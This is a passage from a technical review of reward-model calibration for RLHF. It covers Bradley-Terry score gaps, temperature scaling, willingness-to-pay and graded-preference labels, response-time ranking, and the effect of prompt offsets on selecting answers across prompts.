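*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter standard, which requires the prediction for each pair to match the fraction of annotators who prefer the answer. Testing this requires many labels per pair. If 73% of a population prefer an answer and three people judge it, the observed share can only be 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, so even a perfect prediction will appear wrong. The standard error of the observed share is 26 percentage points.

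In older reward models, the score gap was a poor predictor of how often people would prefer an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gaps were about as large for pairs on which annotators disagreed as for pairs with high agreement, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

### What the tests found

Anthropic published calibration curves for its reward models, which it called preference models, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The curves show how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scored answer at each size of score gap, pooled over many pairs, next to the logistic curve that a calibrated model would follow. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data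 were slightly underconfident.

Anthropic concluded that the scores reliably predicted choices, but only for data like the training data and for scores within the tested range. Accuracy fell when both answers in a pair scored highly. Some of this drop is expected even from a well-calibrated model, because two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, and accuracy should be low when the gap is small. But the paper also reports that calibration got worse at high scores, and attributes this to a lack of training data there. To address this, Anthropic collected new comparisons from the latest policies, which produce more high-scoring answers.

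Not all reward models at the time were well calibrated. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports a reward model with 72.3% accuracy on familiar prompts and answers, almost the same as InstructGPT's reward model. But its expected calibration error (ECE) on them was 14.5%, meaning its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

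More recent reward models are better calibrated, at least against benchmark labels. *RewardUQ* covers models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.10. Most of the smaller models' predictions were close to 0.5, and the few more confident ones were slightly overconfident.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a later benchmark in which each prompt has four answers and one of them is correct. To turn four scores into probabilities they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

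$$P(y_i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

Scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0 and −0.5 give probabilities of 63%, 23%, 9% and 5%. (The formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the exponentials, apparently by mistake. Without them, a prompt offset would change the probabilities.) The team then pooled the predictions for all four positions, sorted them into ten bins of equal width, and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of those answers that were correct. This tests calibration against one correct label and doesn't measure how many people prefer the answer.

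Models with lower ECE also tended to have higher overall benchmark scores, and the two rankings correlated strongly, though not perfectly. The definition of ECE doesn't guarantee this, because a model that gave all four answers equal scores would predict 25% each time and have an ECE of zero. The link probably arises because trained reward models produce fairly large score gaps, which can only be calibrated if the models are usually right.

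The correlation was strongest for the benchmark's Focus category, which tests whether a model notices off-topic answers, and for Safety. It was weakest for Math and for Precise Instruction Following, where answers must meet constraints that can be checked. Thies and colleagues offer a plausible explanation but didn't test it. They suggest that answers in the first two categories can be good to different degrees, so confidence can follow quality, while in the other two a small error can ruin an answer.

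They also prove that calibration for pairs and calibration for the best answer don't imply each other. In one of their constructed examples, all six orders of three items are equally common, but the model gives two opposite orders a probability of a third each. Swapping the two distributions gives an example for reward scores. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, so a reward model that gives all three answers the same score predicts the pairwise rates correctly. But it also predicts that each answer is the favourite of 33% of people, when A and C are each the favourite of 42% and B of only 17%.

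### WildReward

When a reward model is trained without comparisons, its scores aren't log-odds, and the gaps between them have to be converted before they can be read as probabilities. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model using the follow-up messages users wrote after receiving an answer in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% contained no feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model sorted the messages into five levels of satisfaction. Discarding the neutral level left about 186,000 answers, graded from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

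Users sometimes complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a request, and the team corrected 572 labels from such cases. With the corrections, the smaller of the two reward models chose the justified refusal in 90.4% of test pairs, compared with 28.5% without them. But accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right choice, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

The training is ordinal, meaning that it uses the order of the grades without assuming equal steps between them. For each answer the model estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

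$$R = 1 + P(\text{grade} > 1) + P(\text{grade} > 2) + P(\text{grade} > 3).$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 give a score of 2.7. (*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a related family of models that includes Bradley-Terry as a special case.)

The largest possible gap on this scale is 3, so the plain logistic function could never predict a preference probability above about 95%. Peng and colleagues therefore used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(a\Delta + b)$ matches the observed results, where $\Delta$ is the score gap. They fitted $a$ and $b$ on half of the pairs in the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. ArmoRM, an established reward model, had an ECE of 8.81%, but the comparison is fair only if the team rescaled ArmoRM's gaps in the same way. Both figures measure agreement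 with the benchmark's labels.

Accuracy also rose with the size of the gap. It was 87% among pairs with a gap above 0.2, which made up about half of the total. The two WildReward models had accuracies of 77.0% and 78.4% on all pairs, so accuracy on the other half must have been around 70%. A developer could accept the reward model's judgement where the gap is large and send the remaining pairs to human raters. The 0.2 threshold applies only to this scale. For a calibrated Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means only a 55% probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

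### Unfamiliar prompts and answers

A large score gap can favor the worse answer even if the reward model's calibration curve is nearly perfect. Anthropic tested its reward models on examples from outside the training data. In one pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better answer is an admission of ignorance, and the worse one is a fluent explanation with subtle errors, such as a wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the worse answer much higher. People had written both answers, while the training data contained only answers from language models, which may explain the mistake.

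*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that a policy changing during training inevitably produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and that an ordinary reward model doesn't indicate when its scores have become unreliable. Zhao notes that scores far from the labelled data are learned extrapolations that nobody has checked against observed choices. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers can affect calibration differently, so testing calibration on new prompts with familiar kinds of answers isn't enough.

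The direction of the error can depend on which model wrote the answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct result. These models consistently overestimated that chance, and more so for solutions by weaker language models and for harder problems. *CHARM* (2025) found a similar bias in a preference-based reward model, which overvalued answers from some of the 24 language models tested. The study compared the win rates implied by the reward model's scores with win rates derived from human votes.

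One way to detect unfamiliar answers is to give each score a range. In one *RewardUQ* method, 20 small networks score the same answer, and the range extends two standard deviations either side of their average. If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, each give or take 0.5, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 2.0, and the probability that people prefer the first answer could be anywhere from 50% to 88%. Observed frequencies rarely fell far outside such ranges, with an average violation typically below 0.04. A low violation is informative only if the ranges are also narrow, because no frequency can fall outside a range from 0 to 100%. The 20 networks also share one underlying language model and one set of labels, so they may all make the same mistake.

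### Rescaling a miscalibrated gap

If a reward model is too confident or not confident enough across the board, developers can repair it without retraining. Temperature scaling divides every score by a positive number $T$, so that the predicted probability becomes

$$\hat p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{T}\right).$$

A $T$ above 1 moves the predicted probabilities toward 50%, and a $T$ below 1 moves them away from it. The developer chooses the $T$ that makes the labels in a set of labelled pairs most probable. Reward model training uses the same criterion, but here $T$ is the only number being adjusted.

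For the 1,000 invented pairs, the best value is about 1.7. The average predictions for the five groups fall from 0.55 to 0.53, 0.65 to 0.59, 0.75 to 0.66, 0.85 to 0.74, and 0.96 to 0.87. The ECE of the same groups falls from 0.058 to 0.019, and the remaining error is no more than chance would produce in a sample of this size. The earlier gap of 1.0 between answers A and B shrinks to 0.59, which lowers the predicted preference for A from 73% to 64%.

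The pairs must not come from the training set, because training may have inflated the score gaps on those pairs. One label per pair is enough to match average frequencies, but not to check the share of people who prefer each answer. A modest amount of data can be enough. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which studies how confident reasoning models are in their answers, tries 311 temperatures between 0.1 and 50 on as few as 199 labelled questions. In the invented example, 1,000 pairs give an estimate of $T$ with a standard error of about 0.16.

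Multiplying all scores by the same positive number preserves their order, so accuracy and best-of-n choices stay the same. Among pairs, a larger gap also remains larger. But with more than two answers per prompt, rescaling can change which prompt's best answer has the higher probability of being ranked first. Suppose one prompt's best answer scores 1 point above the second-best and far above the rest, while another prompt's best answer scores 2 points above each of three others. Their Plackett-Luce probabilities of being ranked first are 73% and 71%. Doubling all scores raises these probabilities to 88% and 95%.

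Platt scaling adds the constant $b$. Swapping two answers should turn a probability of 0.6 into 0.4, but this holds for every pair only if $b$ is zero. If $b = -0.2$ and two answers have equal scores, the model would give each a 45% chance of beating the other. A nonzero $b$ makes more sense if the formula predicts whether the reward model's choice is correct, but even then a gap of zero should give a probability of 50%.

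Dividing all scores by a single temperature $T$ cannot correct errors that go in different directions. If a reward model overvalues one language model's answers, the division shrinks their unearned advantage but does not remove it. The correct temperature can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar data. In *Know What You Don't Know*, the baseline calibration methods performed poorly on unfamiliar competition problems, while the paper's own fine-tuning method did better. A developer who fits $T$ before policy training should therefore recheck it on answers from the trained policy.

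Developers can also limit the gaps during training by replacing each firm label with a softer one, such as a 90% preference for the chosen answer. The ideal gap for a pair is then $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, whereas with a firm label it grows without limit. But if the developer picked 90% by hand, the gap partly reflects that decision, and the developer can only check that figure against people's choices on held-out pairs.

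Zhao concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and shouldn't treat its raw score as an absolute measure of value. This applies even to a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose 88% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 88% prefer an answer with a safe drug dose to one with a dangerous dose, because the others don't notice the error. A calibrated Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a gap of 2.0, although the wrong choice is trivial in the first case and could be fatal in the second.

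## Does a score gap show how much better an answer is?

The spelling mistake and the drug dose have the same score gap because the gap in a Bradley-Terry model depends on how often people choose the better answer, not on how much better they think it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes a similar comparison between removing an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information, where nearly everyone chooses the better answer in both cases. If 99% of people choose it each time, both gaps are 4.6.

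The score gap equals the difference in hidden value divided by the noise in people's judgments, so two gaps can be equal even when one improvement is worth far more than the other. Suppose removing a spelling mistake adds 0.2 to an answer's value and correcting a dose adds 100. Hardly anyone is in doubt about the spelling, so the noise there might be 0.1. Many people can't judge doses, so the noise there might be 50. Both gaps are then 2.0. If the noise had the same scale for every pair, how often people chose one answer over another would measure how much better it was. But with a noise scale of 1 for every pair, only 55% of people would choose the answer without the spelling mistake, which is hard to believe.

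The size of a score gap doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, which only needs the best answer to a single prompt. It matters when a developer has to choose between models that are better on different prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and model B has better spelling and style on two others, an improvement worth 0.2 on each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 overall.

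### Why comparisons can't settle trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the developer's most preferred model if it only learns which of two answers to a prompt is better. They consider a single developer's preferences, so the result has nothing to do with disagreement between people. The proof constructs a case in which the algorithm must fail:

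1. Only two models are available, and they differ on just two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B gives the better answer to a request for a poem.
2. A hospital and a publisher agree on which answer is better for each prompt. The hospital cares more about the medical question and prefers model A. The publisher cares more about the poem and prefers model B.
3. Both compare answers prompt by prompt. Their labels are identical, however many they provide.
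4. The algorithm receives the same data from both and therefore returns the same model to both. One of them gets the wrong model.

This result describes the worst case, not how often real training goes wrong. Comparisons are enough if one of the available models is at least as good as the others on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in practice by following 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than at the start. That is compatible with trade-offs, though some of those pairs may have got worse because the training generalised poorly to them.

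The theorem also assumes a single error-free label for each comparison, so it does not contradict Skalse and colleagues' result about noisy comparisons. If the hospital and the publisher answered each question many times, with noise of the same known scale on both prompts, one could infer how much each cared from how often they chose each answer.

The theorem also doesn't rule out every kind of ordinal data, although the paper's abstract is worded that broadly. Asking a labeller which of two models they prefer produces ordinal data too, and the answer would settle the example. Expected-utility theory derives numerical strengths of preference from choices of this sort, between gambles. But Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two full chatbots, which makes this data hard to collect.

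### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Their alternative is to ask for a price. Labellers pick the better answer and then state their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get that answer instead of the other one. The reward model learns to match these amounts by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the stated price of moving from answer $y_i$ to the better answer $y_i'$. A five-dollar improvement should then have five times the score gap of a one-dollar improvement, even if the two concern different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough such data, and if money measures value correctly, maximising the average reward finds the best available model. Each prompt can still have its own offset, but all prompts must share the same unit.

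Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data and Chatbot Arena. They reported that pricing made each judgement take about 6 to 10% longer. One labeller valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 more than a rival that consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than its rival.

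To test whether the prices carried information, the team trained one policy on them and another with ordinary DPO on the choices alone, then compared both policies' implicit reward gaps with the prices of held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the policy trained on prices. This shows that prices can be learned to some extent, but the comparison favours that policy because its training minimised squared error against prices. Squared error also increases when the gaps and prices are in different units. The team reduced this problem by rescaling the prices to match the spread of typical Bradley-Terry gaps, but a measure that ignores units would have been a better test.

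Whitfill and Slocum also found that the prices had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is weak because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in judging one pair, not for how strengths vary from pair to pair.

The most direct experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge which was better overall. Training on prices favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, prices led to a preferred model 91.7% of the time and choices 33.3%. Strength of preference therefore contains information that choices lack, but choices alone were usually enough. The team had piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after promising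 results, so the measured advantage of prices may be somewhat too large.

In a simulation, a reward model supplied exact score gaps as labels and later scored the trained policies. Training on the gaps produced a 50% higher mean reward than training only on which answer scored higher. Real labellers don't provide exact gaps, and the results with their data were much weaker. The table shows how often each policy favoured the preferred answer in held-out pairs.

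| Held-out pairs | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The pattern fits the theory, since training on prices lost some accuracy on style and gained some on substance. But most of the figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and they depend heavily on the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.1, the policy trained on prices led 65.0% to 50.0% on equally weighted pairs. With $\beta = 0.25$, both policies scored 34.0%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

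The prices are also open to doubt because nobody actually paid them, although Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis for the view that stated and real payments are not very different. If people overstated every price by the same factor, it wouldn't matter, because the unit is arbitrary, but it would matter if they overstated prices more for safety than for style, or the other way round. The method also assumes that every dollar is worth the same to a labeller, however much that labeller has already spent. Some labels were ratings relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1, rather than prices.

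To make the labellers comparable, the team divided each person's values by their standard deviation. This removes differences in generosity, but also any real differences in how much people care. No two labellers priced the same pair in the training data, so a generous labeller looks the same as one whose pairs happened to matter more. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. A price also doesn't make up for missing knowledge, since a labeller who overlooks a dangerous dose won't offer anything to correct it.

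### Graded preferences and margins

A cheaper way to collect information about strength is to let annotators say whether an answer is slightly better, better or significantly better. Meta used such grades for Llama 2. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the loss as

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big),$$

where the margin $m$ was, in one version, 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A gap of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.31 without a margin. With a margin of 3, the gap has to reach 4.0 for the same loss, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The gap then depends partly on numbers that the developer chose, and a gap of 3 no longer means that 95% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

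Using the margins requires assuming that the steps between grades are equal and that a grade means the same thing on every prompt. The margins also limit how much one improvement can count. If score gaps matched the margins exactly, four slight improvements in style would total 4 and outweigh one significant medical correction at 3. With the values from the earlier illustration, the four improvements would total 0.8 and the correction would be worth 100.

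Other losses use the grades differently. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team multiplied the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1 depending on the grade, which is like repeating the label that many times. Strong preferences then count for more when labels conflict, but the loss sets no target for the size of the gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also multiplies the loss, by 10, 3 or 1, though it calls these weights margins. Apple's developers instead turned grades into probabilities, assuming that a stronger preference means the answer would be preferred more often. If the four grades stand for 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, the ideal gaps are 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

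Afsharrad and colleagues object that all these numbers are set by hand, without any model of how people assign grades. Their method learns cut-off points on the gap scale together with the scores. A gap between the two innermost cut-offs means the answers are about equal, a somewhat larger gap means "slightly better", and so on. They tested it on 448 held-out pairs with seven possible grades, from significantly worse to significantly better. The predicted grade was within one step of the annotators' grade for 72.5% of pairs. The figure for a reward model trained with margins was 48.7%, even after the team fitted cut-offs to its gaps. The margin model reached 77.8% on the training pairs, so much of its weakness was in generalising to new pairs.

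Learned cut-offs don't give the scores a natural unit, however. The paper proves that if every training pair falls between the right cut-offs, scores and cut-offs can grow together without limit, as scores do in ordinary training on single labels. The developer therefore has to add a penalty on the cut-offs. On RewardBench, the new method made 282 errors, 35% fewer than the 433 made by an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on the average score gap in the wrongly ordered pairs, which fell by 87%, from 3.8 to 0.5. But some of that drop may come from a smaller unit, because the penalty also holds down the scores.

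### Response times and agreement

Annotators may also reveal the strength of their preferences without being asked, through how quickly they decide. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference. But response times can't be compared directly, because some annotators are faster than others and long texts take longer to read.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing response times only within groups, called strata, such as the judgements of a single annotator. Within each stratum, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and uses only their order. It treats each comparison as an item in a Plackett-Luce ranking, and the item's score is the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. It adds an item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of the ranking, which pushes the chosen answers' scores above the rejected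 ones'.

Suppose an annotator made one fast choice and one slow choice, with score gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$. The probability of the correct ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

This probability is 0.46 if the fast choice has a gap of 2.0 and the slow one 0.5, and 0.14 if the gaps are swapped. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has the same loss in both cases, because it ignores which choice was faster. With only one comparison in the stratum, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability.

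To measure whether a model has learned strengths, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It is the ordinary correlation, over many pairs of items, between the sizes of the true gaps and the sizes of the predicted gaps:

$$\mathrm{PDC} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|u_1 - u_2|,\; |r_1 - r_2|\big),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the true values of two items and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores. A PDC of 1 means that the predicted gaps rise exactly in line with the true ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Changing the zero point or the unit of the scores has no effect. For reward models, both answers in a pair should belong to the same prompt, because prompt offsets would otherwise distort the gaps.

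Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 6, 5 and 0, so A and B are both good and C is much worse. The three reward models below all rank them correctly.

| Pair | True gap | Scores 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 | Scores 2.0, 0.0, −0.5 | Scores 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| B and C | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and C | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| **PDC** | | **0.87** | **−0.09** | **0.65** |

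The model with scores 2.0, 0.0 and −0.5 has perfect accuracy but puts the large gap in the wrong place. Reversing the signs of all the scores in any column would make every ranking wrong but leave the PDC unchanged, so developers who report the PDC need to report accuracy as well.

The evenly spaced scores in the last column contain only the order of the answers, yet their PDC is 0.65, which points to a weakness in the measure. When each answer has a single score, the gap between A and C must be larger than either of the other two, so a correct order already produces some correlation. Kaufmann and colleagues describe zero as a baseline that doesn't depend on whether the order is right. That holds if a model's gap sizes are unrelated to the true ones, but they rarely will be if the model gives each answer one score and gets the order right.

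The first test of ResponseRank used artificial data, where the true values are known. Each small network learned from 50 comparisons made by simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. The drift-diffusion model in the table is a psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Simulated choices | PDC, Bradley-Terry | PDC, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
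|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Bradley-Terry noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |

The benefit depended on good information about preference strength. When the team shuffled the response times, the PDC dropped to between 0.23 and 0.27. When they pooled all annotators instead of ranking each one's choices separately, it was between 0.33 and 0.42. Both results were worse than those from ignoring response times altogether.

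On real data, response times did not help. MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four of 227 crowdworkers. Bradley-Terry reward models trained on it averaged 52.6% on RewardBench 2. ResponseRank scored 47.2% with response times, about the same as with random rankings (47.7%). The recorded times also included writing justifications and filling in other ratings. A typical annotator's response time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text and only −0.08 with how much the four annotators agreed.

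Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed worked better, raising the score to 55.6%, 3.0 points above the Bradley-Terry model. Using the same agreement figures as soft labels in ordinary Bradley-Terry training added only 0.5 points, which could be chance, so the ranking method seems to have helped. Using the annotators' statements of whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could also be chance.

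But agreement largely measures how many annotators prefer each answer, although the formula gives a slight preference half the weight of a clear one. Four people who clearly prefer the answer without a spelling mistake produce the highest possible agreement, just like four people who reject a dangerous dose. RewardBench 2 offers only limited evidence about strength, because most of its categories test which answer gets the highest score. In its Ties category, several answers are equally correct, and the result also depends on how the gap between correct and incorrect answers compares with the spread among the correct ones. Ranking by agreement improved the results there, which Kaufmann and colleagues read as a sign of better calibration, but the category doesn't test whether a serious error lowers an answer's score more than a trivial one. Calculating the PDC for real data would require true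 values. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest substituting the scores of a Bradley-Terry model trained on a much larger dataset, but that would assume that Bradley-Terry gaps measure strength.

### What Bradley-Terry training picks up by itself

The artificial data also provide evidence for ordinary reward models. In the condition without errors, the better item won every comparison, so the choice frequencies contained no information about the size of any gap, but the Bradley-Terry model reached a PDC of 0.53. Some of this follows from getting much of the order right, as the evenly spaced scores show. The rest must come from generalisation. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that a network with one consistent score per item, which changes smoothly with the item's features, has to fit many comparisons at once, and that this limits how it can space the scores. They add that RLHF would probably work less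 well if the gaps were arbitrary.

Comparisons between answers that differ in several ways are particularly useful for learning how large score gaps should be. Suppose people prefer an answer with a safe dose and a spelling mistake to one with a dangerous dose and perfect spelling. To fit that choice, the reward model has to give the dose more weight than the spelling. If it applies the same weights elsewhere, the score gap will be larger between answers that differ only in dose than between answers that differ only in spelling, even if people are unanimous about both pairs. Repeating the original comparison with more spelling mistakes in the safe answer would show roughly how much larger the gap should be.

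The impossibility proof rules out this kind of learning because it allows any combination of preferences across prompts, with no common pattern to learn from. Real preferences probably have common patterns, which would help explain why choices alone led to a preferred model in 83% of Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt trials. But both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the prompt's importance is the same for both. If a mistake matters more when a patient asks a question than when a novelist asks the same one, labellers can prefer the correct answer every time in both cases without revealing that difference.

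## Comparing scores across prompts and setting thresholds

Suppose a reward model gives the two answers to one prompt scores of 5 and 4, and the two answers to another prompt scores of 1 and 0. A developer who keeps the top half of these four answers takes both from the first prompt. Adding 6 to both scores for the second prompt makes them 7 and 6, so the developer takes both answers from that prompt instead. The gap within each prompt is 1 before and after the change, so the predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer stays at 73% for both prompts.

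Subtracting each prompt's average score turns both pairs of scores into 0.5 and −0.5. The developer then keeps the higher-scoring answer to each prompt, even if both answers to the second prompt are wrong.

### Average reward as a reported result

Prompt offsets do no harm when a developer compares two policies on the same prompts with the same reward model. If policy A gives answer $y_i^A$ to prompt $x_i$ and policy B gives $y_i^B$, the difference in average reward over $n$ prompts is

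$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^A) - r(x_i,y_i^B)\big].$$

An offset $c(x_i)$ appears in both scores for prompt $i$, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference still depends on the unit of the scores. Doubling all scores turns a difference of 0.15 into 0.30, so its size means little to a reader who doesn't know how far apart this reward model's scores usually are.

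Prompts on which the scores are widely spread also count for more in the average reward. Suppose policy A's answers score 0.5 higher than policy B's on nine prompts and 6 lower on a tenth. B then has the higher average reward, by 0.15. But under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer A's answer 62% of the time on each of the nine prompts and almost never on the tenth, so A's average win rate would be 56%. The average reward would be the better guide if the gap of 6 reflected a serious error, but the size of a Bradley-Terry gap can't show whether it does.

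If the policies answer different prompts, the offsets no longer cancel. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 prompts at the median length and scored existing answers with 17 reward models. Every model gave answers to the longer prompts a lower average score, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the halves. A developer who moves to a test set with longer prompts could therefore report a drop in average reward for an unchanged policy.

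The same team ranked five language models by average reward after giving each one a randomly chosen mix of prompts, and repeated this 20 times. The ranking differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in more than half of the trials for some of the twelve reward models, and in none of the trials for four of them. How much the choice of prompts matters depends on the reward model and on how close the policies are.

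### Scores from different reward models

Raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable, even for the same answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of reward model built on the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Those trained on human ratings usually give scores between 0 and 4, the same range as the ratings. The best model trained on comparisons scored the answers in RewardBench from −33.5 to 2.65. A score of 2 is in the middle of the first range and near the top of the second. On the second scale, an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

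A developer can rescale two reward models' scores to have the same mean and standard deviation over a common set of answers. This removes the overall difference in offset and scale between the models, but each model still has its own offset for every prompt. Retraining a reward model halfway through a project creates a similar problem, so average rewards from before and after the change belong on separate charts unless the developer rescores the old answers with the new model.

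Reward models can still be compared on measures such as within-prompt accuracy, calibration and the quality of the answers they select.

### Selecting answers from a pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to measure selected quality directly. It needs a pool of answers to many prompts, with a reward score and an independent quality label for each answer. The protocol keeps a fixed share of the pool, usually the 30% of answers with the highest scores, and reports their average label. It reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

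The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of single answers from 0 to 4. The pool had 378 prompts with four answers each, so selecting 30% of it meant choosing 454 answers. Six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected answers with an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would have averaged 2.83, and sorting by the human ratings 3.73, so the reward models achieved roughly 40 to 55% of the possible improvement over chance. Three of the six were trained only on comparisons, so nothing in their training fixed the offsets that this selection relied on.

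To find out where the rest of the improvement was lost, the team calculated how good the selection could have been if someone who knew the ratings had decided how many answers to take from each prompt, while keeping each reward model's ranking within prompts. This would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points, closing most of the gap. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. Most of the loss therefore came from taking answers from the wrong prompts, although the contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because someone who knows the ratings and needs only 30% of the answers can skip prompts whose answers the reward model ranks badly.

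Trying to remove the offsets by reference centring made the selection worse for all six models. For each prompt, the team generated twelve reference answers with two small language models, scored them, and subtracted their average score from the scores of the four HelpSteer answers. This does not change the order of the answers within a prompt.

| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selection replaced | Rating of answers removed | Rating of answers added | Change in average |
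|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | comparisons | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | comparisons | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

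The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two ratings. For the first model, half of the selected answers changed and the new ones were rated 0.66 points lower than the ones they replaced, which lowers the average by 0.33. Centring moved between 29 and 102 selections away from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, mostly to the third with the worst-rated answers.

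Centring lowered the average at every share kept from 10 to 70%, not only at 30%. It also lowered the quality of selections made by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two general language models that the team used as judges, and by WildReward, which learned from users' follow-up messages. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions about format, centring reduced the share of selected answers that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. The evidence on news summaries was weaker. For four of the six models, centring clearly reduced how much of the key content the selected summaries covered, but one model showed a tiny gain that could be chance.

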